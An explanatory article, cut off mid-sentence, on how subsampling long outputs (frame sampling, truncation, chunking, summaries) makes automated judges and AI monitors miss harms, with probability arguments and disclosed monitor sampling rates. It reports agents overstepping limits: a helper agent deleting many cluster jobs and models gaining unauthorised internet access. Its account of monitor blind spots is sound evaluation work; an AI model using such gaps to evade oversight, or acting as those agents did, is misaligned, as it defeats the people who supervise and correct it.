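# How Subsampling Long Outputs Hides Harms From Automated Judges

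## Why automated judges see only part of a long output

An automated judge is an AI model that reads the output of another AI system and labels or scores it. Most judges are large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots, and some also take images and sound. Developers and evaluators use them to look for harms such as a violent scene in a generated video, a chatbot encouraging self-harm, or a coding agent leaking a password. The whole output being judged is the *artifact*. It may be a video, a chat transcript, a code change, or the run of an *agent*. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. The ordered record of its messages, tool calls and tool results is its *trajectory*, and a judge that watches agents at work is a *monitor*. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use monitors, according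 to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

Human review is expensive, so many researchers have turned to model judges for agent trajectories, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) notes. Checking only the end result costs less, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to get there, and the final state does not show what those steps were. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) analysed a single run of almost 13 million tokens in which an agent and its helper agents wrote a machine-learning paper. Models read text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, so a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 650 hours to read that run once.

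*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the artifact being judged, C is the context supplied with it (such as instructions or definitions of harm) and ŷ is the verdict. When the artifact is long, an earlier step S often cuts it down, so the verdict becomes ŷ = J(S(x), C). *Subsampling* is any such step that gives the judge less than the whole artifact. Tests of judges seldom cover this because most use short outputs. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) was designed to test longer ones, but they average a little over 9,000 tokens, far fewer than a busy coding agent produces.

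### Size, cost and speed

The strictest limit is the *context window*, which is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists 1 million tokens for the company's current models and 200,000 for older ones. If the input alone is longer than the window, the service rejects the request, so someone has to cut the artifact before the judge can return a verdict.

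A two-minute video at 30 frames per second has 3,600 frames. By default, according to Google's developer guide *Video understanding*, a Gemini model receives one frame per second, so it receives only 120 of the 3,600. Each frame takes 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at high, and the sound adds 32 tokens per second, so the sampled video takes 120 × (66 + 32) = 11,760 tokens at low resolution or 120 × (258 + 32) = 34,800 at high. Sending all 3,600 frames at high resolution would take 928,800 tokens for the pictures alone, nearly filling a million-token context window.

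Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 coding-agent sessions from 43 developers for *TraceLab*. They define a step as one call to the model together with the tool calls it makes. A step that follows a tool result adds about 1,750 tokens on average, so a session with 200 such steps comes to about 350,000 tokens. At that rate, the median session, with 15 such steps, had about 26,000 tokens, which any current judge can read in full. A session at the 90th percentile had 135 steps, or about 236,000 tokens. At the 99th percentile, a session had 1,107 steps, or about 1.9 million tokens, almost twice the largest context window Anthropic offers.

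Reading that 200-step session once costs $2.80 at the $8 per million input tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. But a monitor that has to step in before damage occurs must reread the growing transcript after each action, and 200 readings add up to 35 million tokens, or $281. Caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, lowers the total to about $10, excluding the judge's own output and any storage fee. The agent's work in Zhu and colleagues' data cost around $0.11 a step, or $22 for 200 steps, so even with perfect caching, a monitor at these prices would add nearly half to the cost of the run. *Classifier Context Rot*, a study of monitors for coding agents, considers calling the monitor at only some of the steps, which would save money.

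Speed matters when an agent has to wait for approval. Zhu and colleagues found that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated about 43 tokens per second with short contexts and about 29 with contexts near 185,000 tokens, though speeds varied widely at every length. Anthropic also warns that models become less accurate as the token count grows, which is a reason to cut even artifacts that would fit in the context window.

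### Ways of cutting an artifact

The simplest way to sample a video is to take frames at a fixed interval, whatever they contain, and drop everything in between. An event shorter than the interval can fall between two sampled frames and be missed, with a probability that depends on the event's length and the interval. Google cautions that fast action may lose detail at one frame per second.

Keyframes are frames chosen to represent the content around them, typically one per shot or scene. The sampler discards near-duplicates, which removes information about how long something lasted, how it moved, and what small changes occurred within a scene that otherwise looks constant.

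A sampler can also choose frames to match a query. *Adaptive Keyframe Sampling for Long Video Understanding* (Tang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which uses "keyframe" in this wider sense, describes a method that takes one candidate frame per second and has a small vision-language model score each one against the text of a question. Because the highest-scoring frames can all come from one short stretch, the method balances relevance against coverage, meaning how widely the chosen frames are spread over the video. Sampling this way leaves out whatever the query did not describe, including, for a safety judge, any harm nobody thought to list. Google offers a related "agentic" mode, in which the model moves along the timeline and loads only the frames, sound or transcript it needs for the prompt, using up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos.

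Truncation keeps only the start or the end of an output. A judge given the start can't see how things turned out, while one given the end misses the beginning, which often includes the instructions that would show whether the user had authorised an action. *Parsing the Stream* (2026) tested keeping only the end of 12 real agent transcripts. A reader model could usually still identify the user's latest request, but its average score on questions about the run was 0.51 out of 1, compared with 0.86 when it read a structured digest. The researchers designed the questions together with the digest, which probably inflated the digest's score.

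A sliding window shows the judge only the most recent steps, perhaps 20, and moves forward as the run continues. The judge eventually sees every step, but it never sees two steps together if they are too far apart to fit in one window.

*Chunking* means cutting an artifact into consecutive pieces, judging each one and combining the scores. *Multi Agent*, part of Meridian Labs' documentation for the transcript-scanning tool Inspect Scout, describes one implementation. When a transcript is too long, the tool splits it into segments that fill at most 80% of the judge's context window and puts the same question to each. By default, the transcript gets a "yes" on a yes-or-no question if any segment does, and its numerical score is the mean of the segment scores. If one chunk in ten scores 9 for harm and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.9, whereas *max-pooling*, which takes the highest chunk score,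 gives 9. Chunking covers all the text but loses connections between passages in different chunks.

Summaries remove much more of the output. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system at Anthropic that reduces each interaction from up to hundreds of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, and then summarises the summaries. This loses the exact wording and whatever the summarising model treated as unimportant, but it fits hundreds of interactions into one window and makes patterns across them visible. A judge can also receive a summary that no evaluator requested. Coding agents compress their own history when their context window fills up, which happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected. A judge that reads the agent's current context instead of the full log receives the compressed version.

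Extracted passages keep the original words but lose their context. By default, the judges that Pilditch and colleagues use to label the phases of a run receive at most 300 characters of a message, 300 characters of the agent's reasoning, and the names of the tools. An extract can also leave out entire types of message. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner* lists system messages, tool calls and reasoning among the content users can filter out. Without the tool calls, a judge has to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

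The usual excerpt of code is the *diff*, which lists the lines a change adds and removes, with a few unchanged lines around each. It omits the rest of the program, including existing functions that the new lines call.

### Sparse harm and sequence harm

How much these cuts matter depends on where the harm is. *Sparse harm* is visible in a small part of the artifact and nowhere else. *Sequence harm* arises from the order, combination or accumulation of parts and isn't visible in any single part.

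| Artifact | Sparse harm | Sequence harm |
|---|---|---|
| Video | A graphic injury appears for one second in a cooking video | An editor swaps two shots of a fight, so that the person who was attacked seems to have started it (order) |
| Chat | One reply among 300 recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine | Over several weeks, hundreds of mild remarks steer a lonely user away from friends (accumulation) |
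| Agent run | One command uploads a private key to a stranger's server | The agent deletes the original files and only then runs the backup (order) |
| Code | One line in a large change switches off the password check | A new web page calls an old function that returns customer records without checking who is asking (combination) |

Some steps are harmful only in a certain order. Deleting files after backing them up is routine housekeeping, but deleting them before the backup can destroy data. An *order-blind* judge gives the same verdict however the steps are arranged, so it must either flag both versions or pass both. Scoring each step separately and keeping only the highest score (max-pooling) makes any judge order-blind, however capable it is.

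Harm from combination requires two or more parts together, in any order. *Using chunked monitoring to detect deception* concerns deception of this type, where each message looks innocent and the deceptive intent shows only when the messages are read together. Harm from accumulation depends on quantity. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an AI model to click a button on a website. The click could be a test of the site or part of a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and one click is not enough to tell which.

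### Coverage misses, reading misses and structure loss

In a *coverage miss*, the judge misses a harm because it never received the evidence. In a *reading miss*, it received the evidence but failed to recognise it. In *structure loss*, it received the parts of the harm without the order or links that made them harmful.

Suppose a small shop has an agent move its customer database to a new server, and the run takes 200 steps, or about 350,000 tokens. At step 62, the agent saves a spreadsheet of customers' addresses in a shared folder, where the staff expect to find it. At step 137, it asks for help on a public forum and pastes the database password into its question. At step 158, it makes the same folder public so that a supplier can download the shop's logo, and this exposes the addresses. The leaked password is a sparse harm. The exposed addresses are a sequence harm caused by combination,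 since steps 62 and 158 are each unremarkable alone.

If the judge sees only the last 50 steps, or only every tenth step, the password becomes a coverage miss. A better judge would not help, because the forum post is not in its input. The addresses are also a coverage miss when the judge sees only the last 50 steps, because those steps show that a folder became public but not what was in it.

Even a judge that receives all 200 steps in a million-token window can miss the forum post somewhere past the middle and call the run harmless. This is a reading miss, and strong models make them. *Classifier Context Rot* found that three leading models missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first. The weakness varies by model, though. In *The Oversight Gap* (2026), two of seven monitors that did nearly perfectly on short sessions were barely better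 than chance on long ones, while the other five continued to do well.

A judge with a 200,000-token window has to read the output in chunks. Under the 80% rule, each chunk holds up to 160,000 tokens, or about 91 steps, so the chunks cover steps 1 to 91, 92 to 182 and 183 to 200. The judge may well catch the password in the middle chunk. But it misses the harm involving the addresses, because steps 62 and 158 fall in different chunks and neither looks harmful on its own. Neither chunk gets a high score for the addresses, so max-pooling doesn't reveal the harm. This is a structure loss, since the judge saw every token and still missed the harm. A summary can also hide this harm if it mentions both the saved address list and the public folder but omits the folder's name.

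To identify the kind of miss, an evaluator can first check what the judge received. If some of the necessary evidence is missing, it is a coverage miss. If all of it arrived in one piece, in order and with its links intact, it is a reading miss. If the parts arrived separately or out of order, the evaluator can present them again together and in order. If the judge now flags the harm, the earlier miss was due to lost structure. If it still doesn't, the judge has a reading problem as well.

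The usual scores do not separate these cases. *Recall*, the share of harmful artifacts that the judge flags, falls with all three kinds of miss. It also means little without the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless artifacts that the judge flags, since a judge that flags everything has perfect recall. The *hit rate* measures only the selection. It is the share of artifacts in which at least one selected part falls inside the event of interest. This is a sensible test of coverage for the leaked password, because step 137 is the only evidence, but it can mislead for the exposed addresses, because a selection that includes step 158 but not step 62 would count as a hit.

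## What published evaluations and monitoring systems show their judges

Evaluators decide early what a judge will receive, and sometimes record the decision only in an appendix. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) and *VMDT* (Potter, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measure how often video generators produce harmful clips, and both state how many frames the judge saw. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) compares five judges of agent runs and includes their prompts. Pilditch and colleagues list the text limits built into Transect, their tool for labelling what an agent was doing at each stage of a run. Anthropic published sampling rates for its internal monitors in an August 2026 risk report. The rates below come from a summary on the blog rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

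| System | What the judge receives | What it does not receive | Measurement of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in Miao and colleagues | One frame per second, plus the text prompt behind the video | All other frames | Partial: volunteers watched the whole videos |
| GPT-4o in Potter and colleagues | Ten evenly spaced frames, the text prompt and the risk category | All other frames | None: two researchers checked a sample of verdicts |
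| Four generative judges in Wang and Gao | The user's request, up to 8,000 characters of context, and the whole trajectory | Context beyond the cap | None |
| Transect's built-in phase judge, in Pilditch and colleagues | Up to 300 characters each of message and reasoning, plus tool names | The rest of long messages, tool arguments and tool results | None |
| Anthropic's output-only monitor, in rud.is | All outputs with written reasoning from common agent software, and 5% of other such outputs that show tool use | Prompts, which hold the instructions and tool results | Partial: flag rate on constructed attacks |
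| Anthropic's prompt-and-output monitor, in rud.is | 25% of impactful tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic that shows tool use, and about 0.02% of the rest | All other calls | Partial: flag rate on constructed attacks |

### Frames from generated videos

Miao and colleagues gave four video generators 4,400 prompts meant to elicit unsafe content and had GPT-4 score the results. They sampled one frame per second, so GPT-4 received 3 of the 72 frames in a clip from Pika and 16 of the 128 in a clip from Open-Sora. One of the 12 risk categories was "temporal risk", in which each frame looks harmless but the sequence does not, as when a billboard shows the first half of a swear word and then the second. GPT-4 could in principle catch this sequence harm because it received a clip's sampled frames together.

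Miao and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that one frame per second was enough. The pictures in the generated videos they tested changed only gradually, and GPT-4's scores correlated well with human scores. The first reason concerned clips of 3 to 16 seconds and does not extend to longer or heavily edited videos. The human check behind the second was a good one because the sixty volunteers watched the full videos, at least three people per video, and could notice events between GPT-4's frames. The correlation was highest for temporal risk, at 0.889, and lowest for disturbing content, at 0.602. These coefficients presumably compare scores for individual videos, since correlating the four generators' overall rates for temporal risk would give 0.997.

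A judge's ratings can correlate highly with human ratings even if it misses a steady share of cases, as GPT-4 seems to have done. For temporal risk, the volunteers rated 90.6% of Pika's videos unsafe, while GPT-4 rated 81.3% unsafe. If both figures cover the same videos, GPT-4 caught at most 90% of those the volunteers flagged. For disturbing content, the rates were 97.8% and 73.4%, so it caught at most 75%. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 did not fully grasp scenes that frighten people without showing gore, which would mean it misjudged frames it had seen. Missing frames could produce the same gap. The researchers could have tested the two explanations by giving GPT-4 more frames from the same clips, or by showing some volunteers only the frames GPT-4 saw.

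GPT-4 also received the prompt used to generate each video, and was told to base its judgment on the frames. Prompts for temporal-risk videos often describe the change that makes the video harmful, so the text may have given GPT-4 information missing from the frames. Some of its agreement with volunteers could therefore come from the prompt, and that part of the agreement would disappear if a judge received a video without a description. The same applies to *VMDT*, whose judge also received the prompt.

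Potter and colleagues tested seven video generators with 780 prompts in 13 risk categories. The judge, GPT-4o, received ten evenly spaced frames from each clip, and nearly all the clips were shorter than ten seconds. The categories include physical harm, such as flashing that can trigger seizures, which the researchers describe as "undetectable in static frames". In a nine-second clip the frames are about a second apart, so a light that flashes several times a second can look steady or merely uneven. The researchers who checked GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with 77.1% of those on physical harm and 92.9% of those on temporal risk. Agreement was even lower for violence and substance use, which static frames often show, so missed flashing may not explain the lower figure for physical harm.

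For this check, two researchers reviewed 435 verdicts, about a tenth of the total, and marked whether they agreed with each. One agreed with 83.4% and the other with 87.6%, an average of 85.5%. Potter and colleagues do not state whether the two watched the clips or looked at the same ten frames as the judge. The researchers could also see the judge's answer before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

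They also report a correlation of 0.765 between the judge's and humans' overall safety scores for each generator. Because these scores are for whole generators, the correlation doesn't show which clips the judge got wrong. The p-value of 0.045 is consistent with a sample of seven, one point per generator. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.96.

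Elsewhere in the benchmark, Potter and colleagues chose the judge's input to suit the question. To test whether videos matched their prompts, they gave another model five frames per video and had it assess each frame separately. For questions about actions, they gave it several frames together, because a single frame cannot show that a person is moving.

### Why agreement can hide a coverage miss

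It matters whether human reviewers saw whole videos, because people who see only the judge's frames also can't see what happens between them. Suppose two videos differ only between the selected frames, and one of them shows an injury there. The selected frames S(x) are identical for both videos, so neither the judge nor a person who sees only those frames can tell the videos apart. The judge and the person will probably both call the harmful video safe, and the evaluator will record an agreement.

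A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 clips, 100 of them harmful. In 40 of the harmful clips, the harm falls entirely between the selected frames. The judge flags 54 of the other 60 and no harmless clips. Reviewers who see only the same frames flag all 60 visible harms, so they agree with the judge on 994 clips, or 99.4%. By their labels, the judge's recall is 54 out of 60, or 90%, but its true recall is 54 out of 100, or 54%. Adding reviewers would not correct the estimate, because none of them could see the 40 hidden harms.

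In this example, the evidence reaches the judge in 60% of harmful clips and the judge recognises it in 90% of those, so recall is 60% × 90%, or 54%. Reviewers who see the same frames as the judge can estimate only the 90%.

Showing the reviewers whole clips corrects their labels, but the agreement rate can still mislead. The reviewers would flag all 100 harmful clips, including 46 that the judge passes, yet overall agreement would be 95.4% because both the reviewers and the judge pass the 900 harmless clips. An evaluator needs to report recall on the harmful clips and the false positive rate separately.

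A stronger check would use two groups of reviewers who don't see the judge's verdicts. One group would label whole artifacts, and the other would label only what the judge received. Harms that the first group finds but the second does not are mostly coverage misses and structure losses, though some reflect ordinary disagreement between reviewers. Harms that the second group finds but the judge does not are reading misses.

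### Prompts and digests for agent runs

Wang and Gao ran their five judges on 5,219 trajectories from four benchmarks. Four were ordinary language models that write out their reasons. The fifth, JEV, returns only answers to fixed questions, with probabilities. The prompt for the four generative judges includes the full trajectory but limits the context field, which holds background information and notes on where it came from, to 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 English words.

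The cap could still change a verdict, because the judges had to decide whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope. A legitimate action could look unauthorised if the missing text contained a permission, and a violation could look acceptable if it contained a prohibition. Wang and Gao do not report how many trajectories went over the cap or whether the cap affected any results.

Their prompt also has an "evidence log" field, where an earlier screening step could place suspicious passages. They left it empty in this study and added a note that no screening had taken place and that an empty log is not proof of safety. Without the note, a judge might reasonably assume that an earlier check had found nothing.

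These trajectories were short, with a median of between 3 and 12 steps depending on the benchmark and a maximum of 112, so including them whole took little compute. The judges still missed harmful ones. MCPHunt, the largest of the four benchmarks, tests whether agents carry data from one connected service to another where it does not belong. The language model GLM-5.2 returned usable verdicts on 721 of its harmful trajectories and missed 496 of them. JEV missed 238 of 769, but it also flagged 17% of the harmless ones, compared with 2% for GLM-5.2. Unless the cap on context removed something important, the judges either failed to recognize harm in text they were given or disagreed with the labels, which Wang and Gao had partly revised.

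Transect's built-in judge sees much less. Besides the 300-character excerpts, it receives up to 2,400 characters of the task instructions, and it reads the digests in batches of 40. A digest lists the tools an agent used but not the arguments. Listing a folder and uploading a private key can therefore look the same if the agent did both with the same command-line tool and did not mention the difference in its message.

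Transect labels some steps that no judge has read. When the judge's answer leaves a gap, Transect gives the uncovered steps the label of an earlier one, and it places steps that had no digest into the surrounding phase. Pilditch and colleagues warn that an unbroken band of labels on the timeline does not mean that a judge classified every step. The output tables record which labels a judge assigned directly. By default, a separate judge labels helper agents by what the main agent asked them to do, so a helper told to survey the literature gets a label for that request even if it spends its run debugging.

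By default, Transect also has the judge model review its own doubtful phase labels, though users can assign a different model. The reviewing model reads a selection of the same digests, so it can correct a misreading but cannot recover text that the digests left out. Repeated runs of a judge may agree because they all lack the same evidence, as may people who are shown the same frames.

In their case study, Pilditch and colleagues had a model classify each of the main agent's 580 outputs from its full text and tool arguments, rather than from the short digests. The model also saw up to three outputs on either side for context. It read each output five times and gave the same research-activity label every time for 81.7% of them. Pilditch and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones, and they point out that stable labels may still be wrong. They leave conclusions about safety to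 human reviewers, but an evaluator who uses Transect's activity labels to decide which parts of a run to inspect is relying on those labels to find harm.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, published by OpenAI, reports that monitors that saw only an agent's written reasoning did significantly better than monitors that saw only its tool calls and final answers. Monitors with access to everything did better still.

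### What AI companies disclose

AI companies use *offline monitoring* to check the agents their own staff use. A monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted and flags suspicious ones, and people then review some of those. According to rud.is, Anthropic has two such monitors, which lose different information from the transcripts.

The output-only monitor covers every output with written reasoning from common agent software, but it does not receive the user's instructions or the results of tool calls. In the example of the shop's customer database, it would receive both the step that saved the address list and the step that made the folder public. If it judges each output separately, it cannot connect the two steps and misses the exposed addresses, which is a structure loss.

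The prompt-and-output monitor reads fewer calls but receives more of the history before each one. Agent software normally resends the session's history with every call, so the prompt for a late call contains the earlier steps. If the monitor reads step 150 of the shop's run, it also receives the password that the agent posted at step 137, unless the agent has compressed its history in between. Sampling 25% of calls can therefore cover much more than 25% of a run. According to rud.is, about half of the tokens from agent software reach this monitor at some point.

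*Classifier Context Rot* tested a similar arrangement, in which a monitor reads everything up to a chosen action. The paper attributes the idea of checking only some actions to Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Checking at several points in a run improved detection, although later checks cover longer transcripts, which monitors read less reliably.

The 0.2% rate leaves much larger gaps, especially in short sessions where few later calls repeat the evidence. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of cyber incidents. According to rud.is, all the incidents occurred in the traffic with the 0.2% rate. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of agents, but it describes the specific weaknesses only in an unredacted version of the report.

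Sampling rates alone do not show how many harms a company would catch. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, concludes that outsiders cannot tell from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published how effective offline monitoring is overall. GovAI knows of no other AI company that has published anything on the subject.

Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many would get through the later filters to a human reviewer. This matters because, according to rud.is, a second stage removes suspected false alarms and passes only about 50 trajectories a week to Anthropic's researchers.

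Suppose 25% of harmful runs reach a monitor, the monitor flags 90% of those, and the filters keep 80% of what it flags. People would then see 18% of the harmful runs (0.25 × 0.9 × 0.8), while the published figure would be 90%. A test that sends an attack directly to the monitor skips the sampling step, so it cannot reveal harmful runs that sampling would miss.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI considers this weak evidence, since employees may notice only obvious misbehaviour. The comparison also leaves out any harm that employees never came across.

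GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of outputs they monitor for each type of use, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, and the share that reviewers then escalate. Anthropic's sampling rates partly meet the first recommendation. GovAI also asks companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection, and to use synthetic attacks that resemble real ones.

Attempts to defeat a monitor can uncover weaknesses that routine tests miss, but they may cover only part of the system. According to rud.is, a METR employee spent three weeks probing Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In April, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview to clarify that the testing described there covered only one key component of the monitoring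 system.

Some activity never enters the pipeline. In one case rud.is takes from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started helper agents that could act without asking permission, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff learned of the deletion from the missing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without a record.

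A company that has kept its transcripts can search them later for harms its monitors missed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet, and found four. Anthropic disclosed three in July 2026. The fourth happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into third-party systems, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

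## What probability and simple proofs predict

An evaluator can calculate part of what a judge will miss before running the judge. This requires only the rule for subsampling the output and an assumption about how long the harm lasts or how many steps it involves.

### The chance of a coverage miss

Suppose a sampler takes one frame every s seconds and a harmful event lasts d seconds. If the event starts at a random moment, the wait until the next frame is equally likely to be anything from 0 to s seconds. The sampler catches the event when that wait is no longer than d, so

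hit chance = min(1, d/s).

At Google's default of one frame per second, an injury visible for 0.4 seconds has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame, and any event of a second or longer is certain to appear. Ten frames spread over a ten-minute video are about a minute apart, so a three-second event has a 5% chance of appearing. If a light flashes once a second, exactly in step with the sampler, the random start determines whether every frame shows it lit or none does.

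One frame may not be enough to identify an event, since a still from the middle of a shove can look like an embrace. If an event lasts d seconds and the judge sees a frame every s seconds, the chance that at least j frames land inside the event is d/s − (j − 1), limited to the range 0 to 1. At one frame per second, an event of 1.5 seconds gets two frames half the time, and an event shorter than a second never gets two. In *Moment-Video*, a benchmark of questions about brief events, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also warn that a frame taken during an event may not show its direction, its repetitions or what it changed.

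The formula also assumes even spacing. *EvOrderBench* (2026), which tests whether sampled frames establish the order of two events, compares different sets of four frames from stretches of video with a median length of 17 seconds. One set spreads the frames out, while another puts two near each end. With uneven frames, the sample misses any event that fits inside a gap, so each gap of g seconds that is longer than the event's d seconds adds g − d seconds of start times at which the event is missed. A 3-second event in a 17-second clip can start at any point in the first 14 seconds. Four evenly spaced frames, including one at each end, leave three gaps of 5.67 seconds and miss the event 57% of the time (3 × 2.67 / 14). Two pairs of frames, one at each end of the clip with half a second between the frames in each pair, leave a gap of 16 seconds and miss it 93% of the time (13 / 14).

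For agent runs, an evaluator might draw k of the n steps at random. If m steps are harmful and any one of them would reveal the harm, then

miss chance = C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The top counts the selections that avoid every harmful step and the bottom counts all selections. With 20 steps from a run of 200, the chances are as follows.

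| Harmful steps in the run | Chance that the sample contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 20 | 11% |

A sequence harm is much harder to catch because the sample must include all of its parts. If the evaluator samples k of n steps, the chance of drawing two particular steps is k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)). With k = 20 and n = 200, that is 380 / 39,800, or about 1%. With r necessary steps, the chance is roughly (k/n) to the power r. For an even chance of drawing both steps, the evaluator must sample 142 of the 200, compared with 100 for a single step.

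In the shop's database migration from the first section, a random sample of 20 steps therefore has a 10% chance of including the leaked password and a 1% chance of including both steps that exposed the addresses. Taking every tenth step from a random starting point also has a 10% chance of including the password, but it can never include both address steps. Those are steps 62 and 158, which are 96 apart, and the steps in such a sample are always a multiple of ten apart.

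Chunking gives the judge every step, but two related steps may land in different chunks. If chunks are c steps long and the cuts fall at random, two steps that are g apart share a chunk with probability 1 − g/c if g is less than c, and never otherwise. Chunks of 120 steps would keep steps 62 and 158 together only 20% of the time. If each chunk repeats the last o steps of the one before, the probability rises to (c − g) / (c − o), and it reaches 1 when o equals g. But always keeping steps 62 and 158 together would take a 96-step overlap, so a new 120-step chunk would start every 24 steps and the judge would read each step about five times.

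For videos with several events, *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding* (2026) reports both the share of events that contain a sampled frame and the share of videos in which every event does. If a video has three events and each independently has a 60% chance of containing a sampled frame, the sampler catches at least one event 94% of the time but all three only 22% of the time.

### When more frames stop helping

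Let c now stand for the chance that the necessary evidence reaches the judge, and q for the chance that the judge recognises it once it has arrived. Then

total misses = (1 − c) + c(1 − q),

and recall is c × q. For a sequence harm, the evidence counts as having arrived only if its parts came together and in order, so structure losses belong in the first term.

If an event lasts half a second and a judge recognises 70% of the events it receives, sampling one frame every two seconds gives a 25% chance (c) of capturing the event and recall of 17.5%. Sampling one frame per second doubles recall to 35%, and two per second doubles it again to 70%. At four per second, the judge processes twice as many frames but recall stays at 70%, because c has already reached 100%.

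The number of frames also affects q. Extra frames inside the event can raise q by showing motion that a single still misses, while extra harmless frames around it can lower q. *Classifier Context Rot* found that long stretches of harmless activity had a similar effect on transcript monitors. Recall is c times q, so it rises only if c grows by a larger factor than q shrinks. If a denser sample lifts c from 80% to 100% but cuts q from 90% to 70%, recall falls from 72% to 70%. Some video models seem to be limited mainly by q. When Liu and colleagues sampled eight frames per second, people judged the evidence sufficient for at least 278 of 300 questions, but four open-weight models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly.

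The split assumes that a judge never flags an artifact whose harm it did not receive, but a judge may do so by accident or because the surrounding material looks suspicious. If artifacts with hidden harm look just like harmless ones, the judge flags them at its false positive rate F, and recall becomes cq + (1 − c)F. With c = 60%, q = 90% and F = 5%, false alarms that happen to fall on harmful artifacts raise recall from 54% to 56%.

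Using a better judge raises q but not c. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) connects this limit to the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing an input cannot add information the input lacks. The judge's general knowledge can sometimes make up for the missing information, but not reliably. In one of the paper's tests, three judges checked claims with and without the source document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but the best score without the source was 0.587, lower than the worst score with it, 0.775.

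### Why pooled scores are order-blind

Many video filters score each frame separately and block the clip if any score is too high. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a filter cannot detect harm that lies only in the order of the frames, even if it scores all of them.

Let a clip V consist of frames f₁ to f_T, and let s(f) be the score the judge gives a frame on its own. Max-pooling gives the clip the score

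b(V) = max(s(f₁), …, s(f_T)),

and the judge flags V if b(V) is above a threshold τ. A shuffled copy of V contains the same frames, so it produces the same scores in a different order. The largest number in a list does not depend on the order of the list. The clip and its shuffle therefore have the same b and get the same verdict at every τ.

The argument applies to any *symmetric pooling*, meaning any way of combining parts that ignores their order, such as a sum, a mean or a count of high scores. If a judge turns each frame into a long list of numbers, averages the lists and passes the result to a powerful model, that model still receives identical input for the clip and its shuffled version. The argument also applies to attention pooling, which gives some frames more weight than others, if the weights depend only on what the frames contain. *Representation Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper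 on sensing stress with thermal imaging, proves this case. Each frame keeps its weight wherever it moves, and the total of the weights stays the same.

Some clips are harmful in their original order but harmless when shuffled, such as the fight from the first section, whose swapped shots make the victim seem to attack first. No threshold lets the judge flag such a clip and pass its shuffled version, even with a more accurate frame scorer. On a test set of such pairs, the judge's recall on the clips always equals its false positive rate on the shuffled versions, so a threshold that catches 90% of the harmful clips also flags 90% of the harmless ones.

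The same proof applies to an agent run if the judge scores each step without seeing the others, as in the first section's backup example. It does not apply if each score takes the earlier steps into account. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) works with judges of this kind, which read the whole run so far before scoring each new step. Such a judge can give the deletion a high score when no backup precedes it, and the highest score in the run then depends on the order of the steps.

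Sampling by position also falls outside the proof, as Cao and colleagues point out. Suppose four frames score 0.1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. A judge that receives only the first and third frames passes the clip. If the first two frames are swapped, the judge receives the unsafe frame and flags the clip. The verdict changes with the order only because the judge receives different frames. The filter that Cao and colleagues study samples 8 of 97 frames, so a random shuffle has about an 8% chance of moving a single unsafe frame into the sample.

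Two kinds of harmful clip can pass a sampled check. In a coverage miss, the clip contains an unsafe frame that the sampler skipped, and scoring every frame would catch it. In a structure loss, every frame passes on its own and the harm is in the order of the frames, so scoring more of them separately doesn't help.

Many video encoders, the models that turn frames into numbers, add a code for each frame's position. Moving a frame from third place to seventh then changes its numbers, so the pooled result can change and the proof no longer holds. The proof also fails for networks that combine neighbouring frames or process frames one after another. These designs let a judge use frame order but do not guarantee that it will. Cao and colleagues found that shuffling frames barely changed the scores of one widely used encoder.

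### False alarms from many chunks

When a judge reads an artifact in N chunks and flags it if any chunk looks harmful, every chunk is another opportunity for a false alarm. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, the share of harmless artifacts it flags is

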